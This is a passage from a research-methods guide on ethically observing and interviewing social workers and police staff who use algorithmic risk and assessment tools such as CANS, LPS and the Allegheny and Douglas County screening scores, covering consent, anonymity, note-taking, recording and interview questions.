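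People also get used to the researcher. *From snapshots of practice to a movie* describes 15 months of fieldwork, totalling 402 days on site, in two English social work departments. Staff often described the researchers as "one of the team", included them in birthday celebrations and offered to allocate them cases. Someone who thinks of the researcher as a colleague may forget that the researcher is taking notes. A short reminder at the start of each meeting helps, but if the study's aims change, the researcher should ask each person for consent again. Where the Common Rule requires a yearly IRB review, that review covers the project and does not renew anyone's consent.

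Withdrawal is hardest to honour after a group conversation. Suppose one worker questions a score, a second defends it and the team changes it. A month later the first worker withdraws. If the researcher deletes only that worker's words, the second worker's reply still reveals roughly what the first one said. Deleting the whole exchange discards the words of someone who still wants to take part. A reasonable compromise is to keep "the team changed the score after discussion" and remove the arguments. Findings that do not depend on any one person's words, such as the count of Milwaukee consultations in which the team completed the LPS rating late, can stay as they are.

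Researchers can prepare for withdrawal by giving each speaker a code in the notes and setting a date after which they can no longer separate one person's contributions from the analysis. Under the Common Rule, people can stop taking part at any time without penalty, and the researcher should explain the consequences of withdrawal where appropriate. In the UK, the HRA warns that an organisation relying on consent as its lawful basis for processing someone's data loses that basis when the person withdraws. Bournemouth University tells participants that it will usually keep copies of their agreement forms after they withdraw, so a promise to delete everything could be false.

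### What published studies disclose

The methods sections of four papers differ in how much they explain about consent:

| | Saxena and colleagues | Saxena and Guha | Ferguson | *From snapshots of practice to a movie* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | University IRB | University IRB | University and both local authorities | Universities and social work agencies |
| Workers | Emailed form and verbal consent from "participants" | Emailed form and verbal consent before interviews | Individual choice | Consent before observation |
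| Families | Not described | Not described | Social worker asked first, then signed form | Social worker asked first, then signed form |
| Withdrawal | Not described | Not described | At any time, during or after a visit | At any time; three families withdrew |

In both Milwaukee papers, the researchers obtained IRB approval before they observed meetings or recruited interviewees. The 2021 paper does not specify whether the "participants" who received the consent form included people who were only observed. The 2023 paper links the form and the verbal consent to the interviews. Over eight months, the team dealt with about 120 employees and consultants and interviewed 20 of them. Neither methods section explains who among the other 100 or so agreed to what, or how someone in a meeting could opt out.

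Verbal consent can be acceptable, since an IRB can waive the signature if the study carries minimal risk and involves nothing that would normally need written consent. It can also waive the signature if a signed form would be the only record linking someone to the research and the main risk would be a breach of confidentiality. The IRB may also have waived consent for the families, or decided that they were not human subjects. Readers cannot tell which from either paper, though one sentence would have been enough to explain it.

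Researchers in the English studies had less choice about approaching families, because they were visiting them at home. However, Ferguson reports that social workers and managers never raised the study with families whose situations they considered unsuitable for research visits. This spared people in crisis an extra request, but it also let the staff under study help decide which of their cases the researcher saw.

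### Anonymity in a small team

In the Milwaukee participant tables, 17 of the 20 rows have a unique combination of sex, job title and years of experience. The other three all describe female supervisors with nine years' experience. One interviewee runs the permanency consultation programme, so that person's job title alone is enough to identify them.

These details would tell a stranger little if the agency were unknown, but Saxena's thesis names the city, and the 2023 paper names Wisconsin in a heading, though its text refers only to the "midwestern United States". A co-worker, who already knows the agency, could easily identify the speaker of one quotation, which Saxena and colleagues label with the person's job title, degree and 13 years of experience. That quotation is a harmless remark about assessing children's needs, but being identified would have been riskier for the supervisor who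 let consultants score LPS as they pleased.

Withholding even the number of interviewees in each role would be safest, but readers would lose useful evidence. Without the Milwaukee tables, readers could not have seen how few interviewees used LPS daily, or that the two papers probably share a set of interviews.

Between these extremes, a paper can give the number of people in each broad role and report years of service separately, in bands. The Ada Lovelace Institute grouped its interviews this way, with councillors, suppliers and partners in one category. A table with a row for each person is justified only if the analysis uses the combination of details. Even with these steps, someone who was in the same meeting could still identify a speaker, so researchers should not promise workers otherwise.

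Changing details offers more protection but can damage the evidence. *From snapshots of practice to a movie* promised families and staff complete anonymity and altered details in its case examples. A study of an algorithmic tool has less room to do this, because changing a child's age may be harmless if the tool ignores age but seriously misleading if age raised the score.

### Danger to a child and altered scores

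Researchers cannot promise to keep everything confidential when a child might be in danger. Those in the 15-month study told participants at the outset that they would inform social work managers if they had reason to think a child was left at risk. They never found this necessary. But once, a researcher waiting in a car for a social worker saw a father leave the family home with a child he was not allowed to contact because of his violence. The researcher told the social worker on arrival and went along on the search, and the father and child were eventually found.

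The incident shows why a rule about telling managers is not enough. The social worker could act at once but did not know something the researcher knew, so telling the social worker was the quickest way to protect the child. In a case meeting, the responsible staff have usually heard whatever the researcher has heard, so the researcher's duty arises mainly when they know something the team does not, or when the team recognises a danger and nobody acts. In the United States, state law determines whether a researcher must also report suspected abuse to the authorities, and the Common Rule does not override those protections.

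It is harder to judge cases in which a worker alters a score. Suppose a worker changes an answer on the CANS questionnaire so that foster parents receive enough money to keep a child. The researcher sees the change but may not know whether it corrects a mistake, reflects new information or is meant to produce a particular payment. If the researcher reports it, the worker could lose their job, and the study would probably end because nobody else would speak freely. Reporting it would also break a promise of confidentiality, unless the researcher had made an exception for such cases.

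When a researcher is deciding whether to report a false score, the effect on the child is a better guide than whether the worker broke a rule. A false score that raises the payment for a stable placement creates no immediate danger. An answer that hides a child's violence from new foster parents might, and would justify speaking to someone who can correct it. False scores can also harm children indirectly, by taking money from other families or corrupting the data behind future tools. That is a good reason to publish the practice anonymously, but a weaker reason to identify one worker, especially if the whole office does the same. Researchers need to tell workers what rule they will follow before the workers agree to take part.

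### A 90-minute meeting

The following example is invented, but the meeting resembles those in Milwaukee. Nine people attend a planning meeting about one family. The researcher wrote to eight of them beforehand. Seven agreed, and one refused in a private email. The ninth is a lawyer whom nobody had mentioned. The manager who approved the study chairs the meeting. The IRB has waived the family's consent on condition that the notes contain no names, dates or unusual facts. It has also allowed the researcher to stay in the room if a worker refuses.

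| Minutes | What happens | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The case manager describes the family's history | Notes the stage of the case and the kinds of information used, but no diagnosis or address |
| 10–13 | The lawyer arrives | Stops writing and explains the study; the lawyer agrees, except for legal advice |
| 13–45 | The team discusses housing and the child's behaviour | Notes who mentions a tool, by code, and omits the worker who refused |
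| 45–60 | The team completes CANS; the worker who refused disputes an answer and the team changes it | Notes "answer changed after discussion", without the argument |
| 60–72 | The lawyer advises on a court hearing | Leaves the room |
| 72–90 | The team agrees on its next steps | Notes whether anyone refers to the CANS result |

The researcher misses 15 minutes because of the lawyer. If the worker who refused speaks for another eight minutes, the notes cover 67 of the 90 minutes. The notes should record when each gap occurs and how long it lasts, because the gaps limit what the researcher can claim. The researcher can use the notes to claim that the team changed a CANS answer, but not that nobody else's view of CANS was challenged, since the worker who refused may have challenged it several times.

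One reviewer might accept the note about the changed answer because the completed form belongs to the team. Another might object that everyone present knows who raised the dispute, so the note brings the worker who refused back into the study. This objection is strong if the paper will describe the meeting in detail, and weaker if the change will appear only in a total for many meetings.

Whom the lawyer represents matters too. In Milwaukee, the parents' attorney, the district attorney's office and the judge negotiate the services a family receives, so a visiting lawyer might represent any of several interests. If the lawyer is advising the agency, an outsider's presence could weaken the agency's claim in court that the advice is confidential. If the lawyer represents the parents, the researcher has an unexpected chance to ask whether the parents know about the study, and a reviewer might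 want the researcher to stop taking notes until the question is answered.

The waiver for the family is the most contestable decision. There is only one family, the case manager is in touch with the parents, and asking them would take one phone call. A strict reviewer could refuse the waiver because asking is practicable. A more permissive reviewer could reply that the parents may have lost their child to foster care within the past 45 days and need the agency's good opinion to get the child back, so they might agree to anything the case manager proposed. Their signatures would also create a record linking them to the study.

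## Observing team meetings

Once the agency has given permission and the workers have consented, a researcher can start attending meetings. Meetings are a good place to begin because people have to explain their decisions to each other. A caseworker alone can dismiss an algorithm's score without giving a reason, but in a meeting a colleague may ask for one, and the observer can write down the answer.

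### Choosing meetings and cases

The type of meeting affects which tools a researcher sees. In the 2021 Milwaukee paper, teams used CANS at all 15 planning meetings, while the LPS rating came up towards the end of most permanency consultations. An observer who went only to planning meetings might have concluded that CANS was the agency's main tool and learned little about LPS.

Saxena and Guha found the consultations more informative. Staff know little about a family in the first 45 days, whereas a consultation may concern a case the agency has had for years, with a history of legal obstacles and shortages. That is a good reason to attend more consultations, as the researchers did. The early meetings still matter, because 12 of the 20 people Saxena and colleagues interviewed thought the first CANS assessment was the most useful. It gave them a baseline for the child's needs.

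Teams at different stages of a case also work under different pressures. Under the US Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997, a state must move to end parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. A team that meets at 15 months faces that deadline immediately, while a team at five months still has time. If a tool seems to matter less at the later meeting, the deadline may be the reason. Researchers should decide in advance how many meetings to attend at each stage, and report the numbers. Neither Milwaukee methods section breaks the consultations down by month, so readers cannot tell whether the notes cover more new cases or older ones.

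A researcher can observe different families at each stage or follow the same ones. Observing different families is quicker, but any contrast between five-month and 15-month meetings may then reflect differences between the families. Following the same families avoids this problem but takes much longer, and some drop out. *From snapshots of practice to a movie* recruited 53 cases but could follow only 30, 12 of them for a full year. Even then, the researchers saw only part of each case. One family had 50 encounters with professionals during the year, of which the researchers observed 17.

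Supervisors who invite a researcher to "interesting" cases can also skew the sample, since they may find a case interesting because the tool failed. Attending every meeting on fixed days of the week reduces this risk. The researcher should keep a list of meetings that staff cancelled or closed to observers.

### Notes and the half hour afterwards

In Milwaukee, the first author wrote each debriefing document within 30 minutes to preserve fresh thoughts. It helps to keep this document separate from the notes taken during the meeting, so that a co-author can question an interpretation months later without doubting the event. The notes should record what people did and said, such as "supervisor closed the laptop", and the debriefing can add interpretations, such as "supervisor seemed impatient with the tool".

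A researcher who follows the 30-minute rule cannot attend back-to-back meetings, which limits how many they can observe in a day. The 80 meetings in the later paper were scheduled for a total of 92.5 hours, and half an hour of writing after each would add another 40 hours.

The observer can ask the person who led the meeting about anything still unclear, as happened in Milwaukee. Factual questions work best, such as "Was that today's 7ei score or the last one?" A question like "Why did you ignore the score?" suggests that the team ought to have used it, and the leader may make sure the team uses it next time.

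The researcher should label the leader's answer as the leader's own account. If a supervisor explains that everyone had read the CANS result beforehand, the researcher should still record that nobody mentioned it in the meeting. Team leaders may also describe a tidier process than the one their staff followed, particularly if they are responsible for making sure staff use the tool.

### A form for each episode

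Notes from dozens of meetings are hard to compare unless the researcher looks for the same things each time, so it helps to fill in a short form for every episode. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| View before the score | What each person favours, or "not stated" | Two favour closing the referral, one is unsure, one has not spoken |
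| Who raised the score | The person's role, the time, and whether anyone asked for it | Supervisor opens it after nine minutes, unprompted |
| What was said | The score and the words used about it | 17; "That'll be the older brother's history" |
| Decision | The outcome and who announced it | Close the referral; supervisor |
| Any change | Differences from the earlier view, and anything else that happened in between | Same decision, but a caseworker will phone the school first |

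The researcher has to fill in the first entry, on which way the team is leaning, before the score appears, because anyone who knows the score and the decision can easily misremember the team as having leaned that way all along. If nobody has expressed a view, "not stated" is more accurate than a guess.

The last entry lets the researcher record effects smaller than a reversed decision, such as the phone call in the example. It also helps the researcher avoid giving the score too much credit. If a colleague walks in with a police report just as the supervisor opens the score, the researcher cannot tell from the notes which of them changed the team's mind. The researcher should complete a form even when nobody mentions the tool. Otherwise, the collected episodes will exaggerate how often it comes up.

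Who raises the score matters because that person may have authority over the others. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) combined seven observations of tool use in two US county agencies with 26 interviews. Participants described supervisors opening the tool's output in team meetings, and practitioners found the tool difficult to use in a group decision. When a supervisor reads out a high score and the team agrees to investigate, an observer may be unable to tell whether staff are deferring to the score or to the supervisor.

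### The Douglas County recordings

In Douglas County, the screening procedure separated the team's first view from the tool's score. The county introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. For each report of maltreatment, a screening team looked up the family's history, read the report and discussed it. Teams with the tool were supposed to open the score only after this initial discussion. They then decided whether to assign the report for investigation or screen it out without further action.

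The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks children by their predicted chance of removal from home within 24 months. Lasso regression, a statistical method, calculates it from 460 predictors, giving little or no weight to those that add little to the prediction. Risk does not rise evenly with the score. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, while those scoring 20 had a 35% chance. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for every score, but workers discussed only the score.

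In the 41 usable recordings, Eiermann and colleagues found that teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each of the 207 reports, ranging from one minute to 40. History took 3.06 minutes, the new report 4.51 and the initial discussion 2.84, leaving less than two minutes for everything else, including any talk about the score. The transcripts cover about 42 hours of discussion.

When the score matched the team's view, workers acknowledged it and moved on. One worker said that a low score after a decision to screen out "makes sense". Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone criticise a score that agreed with the team.

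Workers had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. A team unsure about a complicated report opened the score and found an 8, which did not help. A worker in another discussion called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third person described middling scores as "useless". These workers had to choose between two options and seem to have read the middle of the scale as "undecided". The tool's percentages did not support that reading, since removal was less likely than not even at a score of 20. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff may have overlooked the percentages, or that the predicted rates differed too little in the middle of the scale to be useful.

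Workers discussed the score most when it surprised them, and they usually looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering the case. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Others suspected that particular facts had inflated the score. When a report mentioned that parents accused of alcohol abuse had been sober for two weeks, the team attributed the high score to "the alcohol". Workers also pointed to circumstances the tool could not take into account, such as a new step-parent in the home where the child was staying.

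Some of these explanations were sound, because the model did leave out the contents of the current report, but others were wrong. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, for example, but the model did not use criminal records. The researchers could recognise the mistake only because they knew which data the model used, so an observer should learn as much as possible about a tool before attending the meetings.

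Eiermann and colleagues found two reports where a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After the team saw a score of 16, a worker urged colleagues to reconsider because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with that decision. The team then alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation covering both.

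### How much the regression can show

Eiermann and colleagues also used a logistic regression to test whether higher-scoring reports were more likely to be investigated. The coefficient was −0.02 (standard error 0.04), and they took the lack of a significant association as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions.

The coefficient is easier to interpret as an odds ratio. The odds of investigation are the probability that the team investigates divided by the probability that it does not. Raising *e* to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which these odds change with each extra point. The 95% interval for the coefficient is −0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or about −0.098 to 0.058. Multiplying the coefficient and both limits by ten before converting them gives the odds ratio and its interval for a ten-point difference.

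| Difference in score | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One point | 0.98 | 0.91 to 1.06 |
| Ten points | 0.82 | 0.37 to 1.79 |

The interval is wide for a ten-point difference in score, although it looks narrow for a one-point difference. If teams investigate half of the reports with a score of 5, the interval allows for them investigating between 27% and 64% of those with a score of 15. The regression therefore does not exclude a sizeable association in either direction.

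The published p value is 0.72, but the rounded figures imply about 0.62. Rounding can explain the difference. For example, a coefficient of −0.015 and a standard error of 0.042 would give 0.72 and a slightly wider ten-point interval, from 0.38 to 1.96. If the calculation treated reports from the same meeting as independent, the true uncertainty is probably greater still, because one team decided all of them.

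Eiermann and colleagues do not say how many reports had scores. Only some of the 207 went to teams with the tool, and some that arrived after 5 pm had no score. The standard error allows a rough estimate. For a single predictor with a weak effect, the standard error is approximately 1 / (s√(Np(1 − p))), where s is the standard deviation of the scores, N the number of reports and p the share that teams investigated. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 20, s would be about 5.8, and if teams investigated half of the reports, N would be about 75. Allowing for rounding and for an investigation rate as low as 30% widens the estimate to roughly 60 to 120. The true number would be higher if the scores were bunched together. On this estimate, the score changed the decision in two or three of every hundred scored reports.

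Even a more precise regression would not measure influence, because decisions can match scores that nobody opened, as in the second invented office. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what a team thought before and after seeing the score. Both reversals followed high scores and led to more scrutiny of the family, which fits the trial's finding of slightly more investigations in high-risk cases.

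But the tool may have influenced even the first view. Teams sometimes guessed the score before opening it, and a worker who expects a 19 may already be arguing against it. One team also decided to screen out a report but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score".

### Field notes, audio and video

A recording preserves the exact words and lets several people code the same conversation. Eiermann and colleagues did their thematic analysis twice, independently, and used memos to settle disagreements. This is not possible when the only record of a meeting is one observer's notes, which depend on what the observer considered important at the time. An observer writing down one remark may also miss the next.

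An observer taking notes, however, can leave out a worker who has refused to take part, which is much harder with a recording. The observer also gets to know the people. Research assistants in the Douglas County study could tell speakers apart within a meeting by details such as clothing, but could not track anyone across meetings. Their transcripts therefore cannot show whether a few sceptics made most of the criticisms, or whether anyone came to trust the score over time.

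Audio is cheaper and less conspicuous than video, but it does not capture a supervisor turning the laptop round or a caseworker scrolling past the score in silence. Video can capture both if the camera faces the right way, but researchers lose much of this benefit if they analyse only a transcript of the speech. Equipment also fails, as it did for more than a fifth of the Douglas County recordings.

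In many agencies, the best approach is probably to record audio and take notes on what people do. In the 15-month English study, researchers recorded encounters between social workers and families, and noted tone of voice, movements and timing on the spot. They transcribed some of the encounters in full and wrote up the rest in detail. An observer studying an algorithmic tool could concentrate on who can see the screen, who looks at it, and when the score appears.

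### The effect of being watched

People may behave differently when they know a researcher is watching. In one Douglas County recording, a worker asked whether the meeting was part of the research, and a colleague replied, "this is why they're watching us".

Eiermann and colleagues accept that this could bias their findings but consider self-censorship unlikely, because workers did not know the research questions and staff chatted about their personal interests to lighten difficult conversations. The small talk is reasonable evidence that people relaxed, but it does not show that they used the score as they normally would. Someone could chat comfortably and still open the score only because the camera was on. The researchers' interest was also easy to guess, since the county had just introduced the tool and given every worker three hours of training on it.

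The camera could have biased the results in either direction. If it made staff follow the procedure more carefully, teams without a camera probably paid even less attention to the score, which would strengthen the main finding. But workers might also have defended their professional judgement more firmly on camera and changed their minds more readily off camera. Comparing the same teams' decisions on recorded and unrecorded days would help to test both possibilities.

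A longer stay does not stop researchers from affecting what they observe. In the 15-month English study, a few families felt they got a better service when a researcher was present. One mother, whom the researchers had observed with staff 21 times, said their presence had made her situation "like 100 times better". Her social workers thought she treated them better too.

The researchers reply that the visits did not seem unusually harmonious to them, and that no participant ever said their presence had made things worse. They acknowledge one exception, a couple who felt that the novelty of a visitor was making their child uncontrollable, and the researchers stopped observing that family. People who have welcomed a researcher for a year may also be reluctant to complain. Field notes would provide more useful evidence if the observer recorded every joke about being watched and every glance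 at the observer before someone opened a tool, then checked whether these became rarer.

### Sitting beside workers at their desks

Much of the work on a case happens outside meetings. In Milwaukee, staff complete the first CANS assessment within 30 days of a child entering the system, but the planning meeting may not take place until day 45. The result may already have affected the child's placement by then. Someone who observes only the meeting might hear little discussion of CANS and conclude that it hardly mattered.

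In contextual inquiry, the researcher sits with a worker, like an apprentice, and asks questions as the work goes on. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, used this method at the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there gather information about a family and run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home. They then recommend whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision and has to go through an override process to screen out a case with a score of 18 or more.

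The researchers made two visits over two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours on observations and interviews. They watched nine call screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions over a total of 1.5 hours. The researchers asked nothing while a screener was on the phone. They asked workers to think aloud when making a decision, and asked follow-up questions afterwards.

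A call screener told the researchers that the allegations in a report had no effect on the score. The screener then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an existing case and ran the tool again, and the score went up. If the researchers had interviewed the screener away from the desk, they would have heard the claim without seeing that it was wrong.

Staff had other ways of working out how the tool behaved. They described betting on scores before running them, much like the guessing in Douglas County. Some also calculated a score with and without a particular relative to see how much that person changed it. Managers had told them little about the model because they feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' theories with the tool's published documentation and found many of them broadly right. For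 instance, workers were correct that more parents and alleged perpetrators on a report raised the score, but more children lowered it.

The official procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to each case, but workers in the open-plan office overheard one another and discussed puzzling scores informally. Records of formal meetings would not include these conversations. The researchers also watched a supervisor screen out a case with a score of 13, partly to spare caseworkers an unnecessary investigation, a reason unrelated to the score's accuracy.

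Several Allegheny County workers felt pressure not to override the tool too often, because an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Some admitted that they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgement. Douglas County staff rarely did this. The difference may be real, since Allegheny County had a special procedure for high scores and had used its tool for about five years, while the Douglas County tool was new. But the Allegheny workers spoke to researchers who had promised them anonymity, while the Douglas County workers spoke in front of colleagues and a camera. People may be less willing to admit in a recorded meeting that they are following a score they disagree with.

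Contextual inquiry can change the work being observed. Someone who has to think aloud may examine a score they would normally skip, or invent a reason for a habit. To limit this, a researcher can watch some decisions without asking the worker to think aloud, and compare how often the worker opens the tool with and without talking. The sample in Allegheny County was also small, with seven recommendations and 14 supervisors' decisions, so it is better evidence of the kinds of reasoning that occur than of how common they are.

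### Fraud reports at the Dutch police

Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) studied Dutch police employees who use software to help assess reports of online fraud, and call these employees "screen-level bureaucrats". They analysed 45 hours of observation and 12 in-depth interviews. An early abstract of the research (Soares, 2021, *Algorithmization at the Dutch National Police*) identifies the software as the Intelligent Crime Reporting tool.

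Members of the public also use the tool. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it has been in use since September 2019 and prompts victims for any information missing from their report. It then recommends either filing the report or doing something else, such as contacting a legal advice service. Victims can file the report regardless of the recommendation.

The tool gave police staff structured data, which helped with administrative tasks and left more time for assessments that needed careful judgement. Staff ignored its advice on the assessments themselves and relied on their own judgement. Because they used some of the tool's functions and not others, an observer should fill in a separate entry for each kind of output instead of recording only whether staff use the tool.

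Observers cannot easily see someone ignore advice on a screen. If an employee reaches the same conclusion as the software, the observer needs to know whether the employee read the advice first. Cases where the two disagree are more informative, though even then the employee may have considered the advice and rejected it. Soares and colleagues conclude that researchers should look at how an algorithm can convince staff to follow accurate advice. Following the advice would be an improvement only if it was better than the employees' own judgement, which hours of observation cannot establish.

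### Going along on visits

Observing workers at their desks starts too late to show how they got the information they entered into a tool. In Milwaukee, case managers visit homes and carry out assessments, and must turn what they see and hear into answers on a form. A researcher who goes with them can find out whether they ask the questions as written, infer the answers from conversation, or fill them in afterwards from memory.

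The researchers in the 15-month English study accompanied social workers on 146 home visits. They interviewed the workers on the way there about their plans and feelings, observed the visit, and talked to them again afterwards. They found that the case files did not record how much time social workers spent with children and families. The study was not about algorithmic tools, but the same gap would matter to anyone judging a score based on a worker's assessment, because the database would not show whether an answer was based on a ten-minute visit or months of contact.

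The interviews in the car may have affected the work too. One social worker said that answering questions after a visit helped with thinking the case through, which may change how a worker fills in an assessment. Researchers can limit this effect by saving questions about the form until the worker has submitted it.

Few teams could spend 402 days in the field, as the English researchers did. In a smaller study, researchers could accompany a few case managers on the visits just before a CANS assessment is due, watch them enter the answers, and then attend the planning meetings for the same children.

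## Interviewing workers about decisions that were observed

Field notes record what people did and said in a meeting, but rarely what they were thinking when they kept quiet. If a supervisor scrolls past a CANS result, the observer cannot tell whether the supervisor had already read it, distrusted it or was looking for something else. The researcher can ask in an interview, where staff may also say things they would not say in front of a manager.

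In the Milwaukee study, Saxena and colleagues began interviewing only after months of observation. They used what they had seen to write the questions and choose whom to interview. The 20 interviews lasted 45 minutes to an hour. They held 17 in private offices and conference rooms at the agency, and the last three by phone because of the COVID-19 outbreak. The interviewer asked general questions about the job and the tools, and also asked people to expand on particular moments from the meetings, such as a complaint about a tool.

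### Starting from an episode

A good interview about a decision starts with one episode from the field notes. The researcher first asks the worker to retell it, then asks about reasons and alternatives, and only at the end asks what usually happens. If the general question comes first, a worker who has just said "I always use my own judgement" may retell the episode to match. The researcher should ask about an ordinary episode as well as a puzzling one, since a worker's explanation of the puzzling case may not apply to routine ones.

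The interview guide below is for an invented episode in which a planning team agreed on a foster home, opened the CANS result and then changed one of the answers. The interview takes place within a few days, while people still remember the meeting.

1. "Could you take me through Tuesday's meeting, from when you sat down?"
2. "What did you already know about the child, and how did you know it?"
3. "How did the CANS result come up?"
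4. "One of the answers changed. How did that come about?"
5. "Was there anything else behind the change?"
6. "What else could the team have decided? Suppose CANS had recommended a Level 4 foster home instead of Level 2."
7. "If the computer system had been down that day, what would have gone differently?"
8. "What happened with CANS at the planning meeting before that one?"
9. "Is that how it usually goes?"

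The interviewer does not mention CANS until the third question. If the worker retells the whole meeting without mentioning it, the interviewer should write that down, because it suggests that the CANS result did not stand out. The sixth question uses Wisconsin's actual foster home levels, which range from Level 1 to Level 5. Foster parents at the higher levels have more training.

Most weak questions ask for an opinion or an estimate when the researcher wants to know about an event:

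| Weak question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust the tool? | "Trust" could mean that it is accurate, that it is fair or that the worker acts on it | When did a result last surprise you, and what did you do next? |
| Did the score influence you? | Asks about an effect that people may not notice in themselves | What did you think before you saw the score, and what was on the screen when the team decided? |
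| How often do you override it? | Workers may answer with what a good professional ought to do | Tell me about the last case where you and the tool disagreed |
| Do you game CANS? | Sounds like an accusation | When did an answer last change after you spoke to a foster parent? |

Saxena and Guha use "gamification" for the practice of changing CANS answers to get foster parents a higher payment. A programme director in Milwaukee rejected the idea that staff were gaming the algorithm, because staff interpreted and bent CANS as they did every other policy. If an interviewer had asked "Do you game CANS?", this director could honestly have said no, even if staff were changing answers to raise payments.

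The Milwaukee interviewer also asked people about their frustration with the "misuse" of tools. The researchers had seen such frustration in meetings, so they had grounds for the question. But someone who had never thought of a tool as misused might have searched for an example to be helpful.

### When people explain their own actions

Even a careful question about reasons can produce a wrong answer. *Using Interviews to Understand Why* (Small and Cook, 2021) describes five ways this happens and collects techniques sociologists have used to counter each.

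People may lie in interviews. In one study, a woman told researchers that she and her husband shared the childcare equally. At dinner, the husband asked her when she wanted him to put the baby to bed, and the silence that followed showed that she usually decided. Observation exposed the inaccuracy, and it might do the same if a supervisor falsely claimed to open every score. Researchers can also interview someone more than once, or begin a delicate question by mentioning that many people have had the experience.

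People also forget. Asking about the most recent occasion helps, because people asked how often they do something tend to describe an ideal. One researcher got more accurate answers by asking when people had last been to a religious service than by asking how often they went. An interviewer in an agency could also put a blank copy of the form on the table to prompt the worker's memory.

Honest people with good memories may still explain an action with a reason that only made sense later. Small and Cook call this reasonableness bias. In their example, some people explained after a house explosion that they had run out before the house could explode, though the first blast had given them no reason to expect others. To notice such a mistake, the interviewer must know the order of events. Suppose a worker says the team closed a referral because the score was low. If the field notes show that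 the team decided before anyone opened the score, that explanation cannot be right.

Another bias makes actions sound more deliberate than they were. A worker who skipped a score out of habit will probably come up with a reason if asked why. The usual remedy is to ask how it happened, which lets the worker say, for example, that the page was slow to load and everyone moved on.

Finally, people tend to stop explaining after they give one sufficient reason. A Salvadoran immigrant told a researcher that she had stayed in San Francisco, instead of joining her husband in Washington, because of the snow. When the researcher asked again at their next meeting, she explained that she had found babysitting work and could support herself. This is why the guide includes the fifth question, about anything else behind the change.

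The interviewer has to fit the technique to the problem. Small and Cook warn that a person who has honestly given one of several motives may add others that played no part if the researcher treats them as a liar. Some techniques for detecting lies, such as making people tell their story in reverse order, come from interrogation and would be a poor choice with busy social workers whose goodwill the study needs.

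### Who was in the Milwaukee sample

The researchers recruited 20 people who regularly attended the meetings and had more experience with the tools. Eight were supervisors, six provided or managed permanency consultations, two were data specialists, one was a programme director, one was a clinical therapist, and only two were case managers.

Saxena and Guha chose experienced staff because turnover among case managers was high and because senior people could explain the wider system and its obstacles. All eight supervisors had been case managers. The median experience in the sample was 10.5 years, and only one person had less than three.

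These interviewees were better placed to explain how CANS became tied to foster parents' pay than how a newcomer uses it. Fourteen of them worried that algorithms might become a safe default for most caseworkers. The programme director described new graduates as "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day". That may be true, but it is a senior manager's account of junior staff. The least experienced interviewee, a case manager with two years in the job, praised 7ei because the team used it together, which neither confirms nor contradicts the director's description.

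Second-hand accounts can be hard to spot when the speaker says "we". In the 2023 paper, a permanency consultant described a foster child whose mental health worsened every holiday season, and said "we edit scores in anticipation". The 2021 paper's participant table does not list CANS among the tools this consultant used in daily work. That paper quotes the consultant on the same child, but without the sentence about editing scores. The interviewer would have needed to ask who had changed which answer, and whether the consultant was there.

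Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting interviewees from each observed episode. They could interview the person who chaired the meeting, the person who filled in the form and someone who said little, making sure that at least one of them is a newcomer. Where turnover is high, it makes sense to interview new case managers soon after they start.

### Assessments and algorithms

Staff in Milwaukee thought of their tools as assessments. Saxena and colleagues report that 17 of the 20 interviewees were unaware of the algorithms in use until the interviewer "nudged" them. Yet 17 people also readily called CANS the "rate-setting tool", so they knew what the computation did but had a different name for it.

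The interviewer asked one permanency consultant how CANS worked. While answering, the consultant realised that staff "put in the scores, and it generates the rate", and then said that CANS should not be tied to money. The consultant had complained about this link many times before, so the objection did not come from the interviewer. With other interviewees, it would be harder to tell whether the interviewer had prompted an objection. If a researcher defines an algorithm and then asks about its problems, the worker may repeat familiar criticisms of algorithms in general.

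A cautious interviewer would use the staff's own name for the tool, ask what happens after they submit the form, and avoid the word "algorithm" until near the end. The transcript should mark where the interviewer introduced the word, so that an analyst can separate what people said unprompted from what they said after hearing it.

### Passing on a colleague's concern

The Milwaukee researchers sometimes told one interviewee what another had said. A clinical therapist had pointed out that children's behaviour often gets worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to face what happened to them. CANS records the worse behaviour without that context. Caseworkers did not seem to know of this concern. A supervisor had separately complained that CANS misses trauma because it focuses on visible behaviour. When the researchers passed on the therapist's point, the supervisor replied that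 trauma does not always show in behaviour, and that CANS may be measuring the wrong things altogether.

By doing this, the researchers connected two criticisms from people who saw different parts of a child's case. They also learned that the therapist's concern had not spread through the agency, which separate interviews might not have shown as clearly. The supervisor did more than agree, which suggests some independent thought.

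The supervisor already disliked CANS and had just heard that a mental health specialist disliked it too. We would expect someone who has found an ally to criticize more strongly, so the supervisor's reply should not count as a second, independent report of the therapist's concern. The researcher could have reduced the problem by also offering an opposing view, for example by asking, "Some people think worse scores after therapy are a warning sign, and others think they are normal. What have you seen?"

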